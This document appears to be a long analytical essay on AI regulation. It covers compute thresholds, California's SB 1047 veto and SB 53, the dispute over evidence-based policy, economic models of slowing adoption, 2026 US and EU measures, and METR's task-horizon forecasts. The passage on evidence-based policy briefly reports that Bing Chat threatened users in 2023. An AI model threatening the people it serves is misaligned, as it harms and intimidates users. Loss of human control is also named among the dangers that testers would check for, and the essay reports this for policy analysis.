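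Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues sampled AI crises involving biology, hacking, loss of control and concentration of power. They asked whether each government capability would help, whether anything could replace it, and whether officials could improvise it in time. In their pilot, coordination between institutions ranked near the top under most decision rules, and officials could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities rated. One first step that takes few resources is to decide in advance which institution would lead the response to each kind of crisis.

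General preparation can be worth buying even when it works less well than a specialised defence. Suppose there are four possible crises, each with a 10% chance, and two preparations that each cost 10. One averts a loss of 100 but works in only one of the crises, so its expected benefit is 10. The other averts a loss of only 50 but works in all four, so its expected benefit is 20. If one crisis had a 40% chance and the others could not happen, the preparation specialised for that crisis would be better, with an expected benefit of 40 compared with 20 for the general one.

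The pilot is too small to settle what governments should buy. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and their method does not specify when to spend the money. Even a good emergency response cannot prevent deaths that occur before it begins. For biological weapons, governments could combine emergency response with preventive measures that do not depend on measuring any AI model, such as the restrictions on buying synthetic DNA that Karnofsky mentions. These restrictions could stop an attacker who got expert advice from a model without safeguards.

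## AI laws written ahead of the evidence

A law can take years to pass and has to specify in advance which AI models it covers, while a company can change its own safety policy in a day. Between 2023 and 2026, legislators in Europe and the United States wrote rules for models nobody had built and abilities nobody had demonstrated. Several of these rules used the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for how dangerous it might be.

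### Training computation as a stand-in for capability

Training a language model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, commonly estimated at six per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so the total gives a rough forecast of what a model will be able to do. The developer knows the total before training starts, when there is no model to test.

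| Rule | Threshold in operations | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Developers report their training and safety tests to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Developers evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (never in force) | 10²⁶, and a training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability and audits |
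| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Disclosure, with more duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Under the EU Act, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can add models below it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it would take about a year and a half to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds.

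The thresholds have tracked capability only loosely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists eight examples of the most capable models of March 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek built one of them, R1, on a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training that earlier model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Turning it into R1 took a smaller amount of further training. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another model on the list, took a similar total. Models can also gain ability by using more computation on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

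A fixed threshold also corresponds to greater ability as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁵ a little over three years later. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advise legislators to allow for replacing the measure itself as well as updating the number.

How much a threshold's imprecision matters depends on what the rule requires for models above it. Suppose a threshold covers 20 models, one of them dangerous, and catching that one would avert a loss of 50. Testing every model at 1 each would be worthwhile, since the total cost is 20, but delaying every release at 5 each would cost 100, more than the loss averted. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend computation thresholds on similar grounds. If a rule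 only makes developers register their models, a badly placed threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork. Rules that restrict what developers can release need more careful analysis, though Casper and colleagues think computation may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

California came close to enacting a much stricter law than the federal reporting rule. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, as the bill was titled, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely before starting to train it. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists annual audits, a new regulatory board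 and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general would have received the safety plans and could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Legislators amended the bill at least six times between May and August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. An early version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any others that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well. Including the second group would have tied the law more closely to capability, but developers would have been less sure whether it applied to them. The final version defined covered models by computation and cost instead.

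The bill was mainly meant to prevent disasters that had not happened, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon made with an AI model's help. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models. That was true of the models of 2024, but the bill concerned later ones. Casper and colleagues compare this kind of reassurance with the record of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded. If the chance of disaster on each flight is 10%, there is still a 39% chance of nine safe flights in a row.

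Opponents also argued that AI's benefits were concrete while its catastrophic risks were speculative. Some cited Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) answers that Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases, he thinks a large margin of safety is sensible and regulators need less evidence. He still wants them to get that margin in the least costly way, and whether SB 1047 did so is open to dispute.

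Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The Hill quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill might hold back useful innovation. He also insisted in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that any California law rest on "empirical evidence and science".

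Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger, as R1 showed a few months later. But that is a reason to cover more models or choose a better measure, and it is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the bill would curtail innovation. Wiener noted the same tension in a statement from the California State Senate. He added that companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that Congress was paralysed, so the veto left developers with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

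Newsom also asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. Such an analysis would extrapolate from trends, so his standard did not strictly require anyone to demonstrate a dangerous capability first. He did not say what trajectory would have been enough.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors proposed a standard of this kind in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that policymakers should have strong evidence of the risks if they adopt "highly committal" measures. The break-even rule only partly supports this, because a very large potential harm can justify an expensive measure on thin evidence.

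Casper and colleagues argue that a high bar for evidence favours inaction because the evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed Bing Chat after it threatened users in 2023 but never published a report on how the problem had happened. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure more than harms that spread through a society, and much of their funding comes from the companies that regulation would affect. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had 17 authors, five of whom had industry ties that the article did not disclose, although a later note acknowledged that some had unlisted affiliations.

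Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. The comparison is useful as a warning about motives but weaker as an argument about AI. By 1965 researchers had extensive evidence of smokers dying, but nobody had observed a catastrophe caused by AI when Casper and colleagues wrote. A company that benefits from delay can still be right that the evidence is thin.

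Their most useful distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one.

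The value of such rules can be estimated the same way as the value of the spy satellite photographs. If preparing again costs 10 and averts a loss of 100, and the danger has an 8% chance of arriving, a perfect warning is worth 0.08 × 90, or 7.2, to a government that would otherwise do nothing. If disclosure has a one-in-three chance of producing that warning and never raises a false one, it is worth 2.4. A disclosure rule that costs less than 2.4 is worth having even though the danger is too unlikely to justify preparing now.

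The calculation assumes that a government can act on the warning in time. It also assumes that companies disclose what matters, which is why Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Without a legal duty to keep records, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer may later obtain the documents.

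By mid-2025 the two sides had moved closer together. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for a report on regulating frontier models, and Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. The report, published in June 2025, counts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harms. It recommends publishing more information about models, protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and using outside evaluators, but takes no position on any particular bill.

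### What SB 53 required

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | No requirement |
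| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophic harm is unreasonable | No general power to block a release |

SB 53 partly answers Wiener's objection to voluntary commitments by letting the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its published safety plan. But the developer writes the plan and can revise it if it publishes the reasons. The law would not stop a developer from removing a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, though the public would see the change. The maximum fine is also small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

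Newsom's worry about a false sense of security also applies to SB 53, since a published plan may reassure people more than it should. Still, the law is easy to justify on the evidence available in 2025 because it imposes a small burden and gives regulators information they did not have.

### Whether binding rules can arrive in time

In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency laws alone were no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024, he recalls, it was clear that AI might one day act dangerously on its own or help people make biological weapons, but not what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping they would produce evidence to help legislators write precise rules later.

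He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of what Mythos Preview could do. He would base the rules on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computation threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

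Amodei's account of 2024 leaves out some of what Anthropic thought at the time. That August, he wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic could also afford the tests more easily than a small competitor could. Even so, his argument that rules should become stricter as the danger becomes clearer is sound, as long as legislators can act quickly enough.

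Lawmakers' record suggests that they can't wait for the evidence and still act in time. California took about 23 months to get from the first version of SB 1047 to a weaker law in force. At that speed, a federal law begun in June 2026 would take effect in May 2028. Amodei thinks one or two more years of progress at the current rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also writes that Congress can take several years to act and that early government measures were already at least a year behind.

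Lawmakers would have had to start a binding law that took 23 months in May 2024 for it to be in force when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. SB 1047 was before the legislature at that time, and Amodei considers that period too early for detailed rules. If he is right about both the evidence and the speed of legislation, lawmakers could not have waited for enough evidence to write detailed rules and still had an ordinary law in force by the announcement.

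Legislators could avoid the problem by creating an agency early and giving it staff and access to models, but letting it require tests or block releases only after a trigger specified in the law. The agency would then need weeks rather than years to respond. This resembles the low-cost first step that Sunstein recommends, but a future government could misuse the power, which is why Amodei wants protections against political favouritism.

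He also says governments may later need stricter controls, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He would lay the foundations now but wait to impose the controls until the danger emerges. That will work better if the foundations include the legal authority to impose them, because a second law could take as long to pass as the first.

### When models of regulation favour delay

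Economists have tried to work out when uncertainty about harm justifies slowing a technology down. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may have a hidden danger. If the danger appears, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back.

In a simplified version of their rule, in which the two technologies suit every industry equally well, an industry should switch when

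N − O > pλη × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1)N/(r − G)].

N and O are what the industry produces with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, p is the probability that the danger exists, λ is the yearly chance that it appears if it exists, and η is the chance that the industry is then stuck. The bracket is the resulting loss, where r is the discount rate, g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and d is the damage as a multiple of output.

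The probability that the technology is dangerous falls as years pass without a disaster. In the paper's example, it starts at 20%, and a danger that exists takes 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. If the damage would be between one and five times output, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt a technology that grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

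Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives the better technology a slower schedule for two reasons. They assume that harm grows with capability, so a faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a delay loses a smaller share of them. Under their numbers, the first industries should switch sooner when growth is faster, in about year 9 instead of year 18, but the most dangerous ones should wait much longer.

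In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. One remedy is to keep it out of the most dangerous industries until a set date. The 40- and 60-year figures should not be read as advice about AI. The example assumes that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so waiting loses little output at first, and the paper stresses how uncertain the inputs are.

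The result also assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that learning about harms mainly by using AI generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. Learning from use seems right for a homework tool that a school can stop using, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone start a pandemic, because the first clear evidence might be the pandemic itself.

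A regulator can sometimes learn from limited use of an AI system. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, a tax on expected harm would work less well because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they believe.

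In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. They find that an adjustable cap on how quickly a developer can scale up a technology gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the developer knows. A developer that privately learns of a danger can still scale up more slowly than the cap allows.

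### When regulators overestimate a catastrophe

A regulator who follows any of these models needs an estimate of the damage, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when that estimate is far too high. The paper calls an event a "red line" if its expected damage is large enough to make a regulator delay or ban AI. Suppose the threshold is an expected loss of 50, and someone describes a disaster that would cost 10,000. If its true probability is one in 10,000, the expected loss is only 1. But if a frightened official puts the probability at 1%, the estimated loss is 100, and the regulator imposes an unjustified ban.

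Carpenter and colleagues propose having one group write disaster scenarios and another estimate their probability. The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, including the wind speed, and asks each insurer to estimate its losses. For AI, a separate team of risk analysts could read a frightening scenario sceptically and give it a very low probability.

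In their model, the process helps if the analysts' errors about probability shrink enough as the imagined disasters become more extreme. That is an assumption, and the neglect of probability that Sunstein describes would work against it. If the analysts are as frightened as the writers, the process can produce a false alarm, most easily in its early rounds. But it also guards against overlooking dangers that have never occurred, which analysts who consider only past disasters will miss.

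### Different triggers for different policies

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) matches each kind of AI policy to its own evidence, whereas the dispute over evidence often treats AI regulation as a single decision. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers revised it.

| Policy | When to act | Why |
|---|---|---|
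| Safety and security | When a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, before release | The danger exists even if few people have access |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecast | They take years to build, and stopping and restarting is costly |
| Help for displaced workers | When job losses or falling wages appear | The effects are measurable, and the response can grow with them |

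The table is easier to apply to spending than to law. A government can increase unemployment benefits after people lose their jobs, but only if it has already built a system to deliver them. Sarma and colleagues say this can take years of legislative and administrative work. Safety rules have the same problem, because the ability to test models before release has to exist before a model demonstrates any capability.

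Sarma and colleagues recommend naming triggers for reconsidering a policy, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself. They are wary of automatic responses to these triggers, because policy has changed little even as AI models have passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable. People also dispute what a milestone means once a model reaches it. That is a fair objection to automatically banning a model, but a weaker one to automatically starting an investigation or an outside test, since a mistake there would do little harm.

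They also describe the harms of overpreparing. Compliance may favour large companies over new ones, and restrictions may discourage research. These harms are hard to see, so a regulator who compares them with a vivid catastrophe will tend to underweight them.

### The American and European measures of 2026

In 2026 the US government had no binding federal system for testing frontier models. In June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New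 De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

The withdrawal shows that a government can act in days if it already has a suitable legal power. Acting so suddenly also had drawbacks, because export controls were not designed for approving AI models, and customers lost access for 19 days without a published standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this was a false alarm, since the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). That secrecy also prevents other regulators from learning from the episode.

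The next measures were slower and voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for all AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Six companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

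The accord came late for AI-assisted hacking. The companies signed it almost six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a month after the comparable GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. Auditors can still reduce the risk from later models, but they have less authority than the testers Amodei proposed in June, because the accord is voluntary and gives nobody a new power to block a release.

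The EU passed its law early and then postponed part of it. Its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The duties for general-purpose models above the computation threshold had applied since August 2025. The European Commission first proposed the high-risk rules in April 2021, so more than six and a half years will have passed before they apply to any company.

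The delay had a reasonable case behind it, because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Waiting helps if the standards arrive and make the rules work better, but in the meantime people whom a faulty system rejects for a job have less protection. The same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people. That ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators could act faster on these apps because the harm was already visible and the rule was simple.

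The postponement also gives companies a reason to wait before preparing for the next deadline. Those that prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance at least 16 months before they needed it, while those that waited saved the money. If companies expect another postponement, more of them will wait, and fewer will be ready if the deadline holds.

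## The trend in how long a task AI can complete

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for a trajectory analysis of AI capabilities. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR tracks how long a task a leading model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues reported in March 2025 that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

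METR updated its figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Unlike the missile analysts of 1957, anyone forecasting AI has a measured series to extrapolate. The dispute is mostly about whether a week of work on METR's tests resembles a week of work in an office.

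### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. To measure it, METR needs to know how long each task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes hiring professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores the results. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would.

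*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that there are 228 tasks and that people typically made about four attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's figure instead.

METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = α/β. For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so log₂ t is lower by 1.39/β. If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours.

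A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model has about an even chance of success across such tasks overall, but its chance on each one varies. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore be reliable at a particular dangerous task long before its horizon reaches the length of that task.

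### Extending the trend to a month of work

If the doubling time is D months, the time for a horizon to grow from H₀ to H₁ is

D × log₂(H₁/H₀).

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach a month-long horizon about 14 months after that release, in about April 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 27 months, until about May 2028.

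The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of that range and for the working week that METR reported in November.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Months at the faster rate | Months at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (February, low end) | 5.0 | 18 | 35 |
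| 12 hours (February, central) | 3.8 | 14 | 27 |
| 66 hours (February, high end) | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |
| 40 hours (November) | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |

A large error in the measured horizon changes the forecast date fairly little, for the same reason that transistor forecasts were more accurate about dates than about costs. If every horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach a month-long horizon 3.3 doublings later than forecast, which is 12 months at the faster growth rate and 23 at the slower. An error in the growth rate matters more because its effect increases the further ahead the forecast goes, as in Farmer and Lafond's formula for cost forecasts.

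The doubling time has been getting shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. The doubling time might shorten further if AI helps to build its successors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

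The definition of the horizon also gives a reason to expect faster growth. A system that could do anything a person can do would have no upper limit on its horizon, so at some point the horizon should grow faster than any fixed doubling time allows. METR (2026) considers this a good argument but warns that forecasts depend heavily on how sharply growth speeds up, and there is little data on that.

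The past data can't show which curve the trend will follow. When METR compared curves in March 2025, steady doubling fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a certain date. With newer data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible curves about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. The figures of 14 and 27 months therefore each depend on an assumption, and the true date could fall outside that range.

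### How far measurement errors could change the trend

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

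These results are compatible because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the predicted date when AI reaches a month-long horizon by about four months at the faster rate or eight at the slower.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones could change the slope of the trend. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and METR would be understating the time horizons of recent models and the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened.

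Nguyen and Fithian examined whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same gain in ability. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Among tasks that took people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

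This makes the long-run trend a weaker measure of ability, because models passed through the easy region on the way to a 50-minute time horizon. It does not explain why growth has been faster since then. Outside that region, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's earlier task set had so few long tasks that in May 2026 METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The results also became more sensitive to the analysis as models completed more of the set. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated recent horizons, which lowered some of them by 20%. At the faster rate, a 20% reduction changes a predicted date by only about five weeks. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how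 long people would take on them, so the 40-hour and 12-hour figures are not strictly comparable.

METR also answers sceptics by pointing to similar exponential trends in other subjects, though the task lengths differ. A critic on the news site Transformer replies that the tests behind those trends have the same faults: annotators guessed how long many of the tasks take people, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on this kind of problem. If so, the other trends support METR's finding much less than they appear to, because all the tests could be wrong in the same direction.

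### The gap between benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Developers can use the same kind of checking to train models by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this training works well, and cautioned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

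METR's November update included tasks that call for more judgment, such as designing new tests of AI systems. METR's own researchers scored the models' designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated the best test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends for such work to remain hard to establish.

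In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The index therefore did not reflect a difference that an employer would care about.

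The largest body of evidence on real tasks comes from a developer, OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents, when given research tasks by staff, completed them without human help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

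If success falls with task length about as it does in the example curve above, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's tests gave a horizon of about 40 hours in the same autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement and the 46% result can both be true, because an agent that completes some multi-day tasks may still fail at half of the much shorter ones. But someone who read only the announcement could easily have overestimated how much work OpenAI's researchers can hand over.

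The gap is wider at a higher success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply with the ones he calculates from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he derives a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the horizon from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about nine minutes).

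Those numbers greatly change the forecast. A horizon of 167 hours is 9.7 doublings away from 12 minutes, which would take almost three years at the faster rate and more than five and a half at the slower. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied. A widening gap would be a more serious problem for forecasters than a large but constant one, because they could not correct for it by adding a fixed delay.

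Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam lists among the replies to his article. A colleague's request may be badly worded or depend on missing data, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. If 15% of real requests are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all requests. On the example curve, that makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter. This could explain part of a 33-fold gap, but it would leave a gap of more than sixfold.

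OpenAI's own figures also imply faster growth than Naam's. On the example curve, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length corresponds to about 1.75 doublings. The rise took seven months, so the doubling time was about four months, close to METR's. Naam's figure is for 80% reliability and covers a shorter period, and agents may have become able to do more kinds of work without becoming dependable at the easier kinds. The tasks may also have changed, because researchers who see better agents may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement, or learn to choose work that suits the agents, which would exaggerate it.

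Benchmarks clearly overstate how much ordinary work AI can take over, but they may be a better guide to some dangers. Hacking is more like METR's tasks than like designing a research project, because a program can check immediately whether an attack on software has worked. An attacker can also try many times and needs only one success. Someone defending a hospital's computers therefore has more reason to follow the benchmark trend than someone forecasting when AI will replace the hospital's managers.

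### The forecast that AI would replace radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The next year, Stanford researchers reported that their model detected pneumonia in a set of chest X-rays better than the average of the four radiologists they tested.

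Demand for radiologists rose. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions that year and that the share of unfilled jobs was the highest ever. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Mousa gives several reasons. Models did worse in hospitals than in tests, and regulators and insurers were reluctant to let them work alone. Radiologists also spend much of their time on work other than reading scans, such as talking to patients and doctors. When AI did make reading scans faster, hospitals could order more of them.

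Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Luckily, hospitals ignored the advice to stop training radiologists. A pause would have been slow to reverse, because an American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school. If careers last about 30 years, taking no trainees for five years would eventually remove about a sixth of the workforce. Hospitals that noticed the shortage and resumed training would wait at least another five years for the first new radiologists.

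The case is a good reason not to predict the end of a profession from a test score, but it is a weaker guide to how soon AI will do AI research. OpenAI can use an agent internally without a regulator's approval, and a failed experiment does not injure a patient. Its researchers already use agents throughout the day. The delay between a good test score and real use should therefore be shorter at OpenAI than in a hospital, although a researcher's job also includes work that METR's tests leave out.

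### How recent forecasts of AI progress have scored

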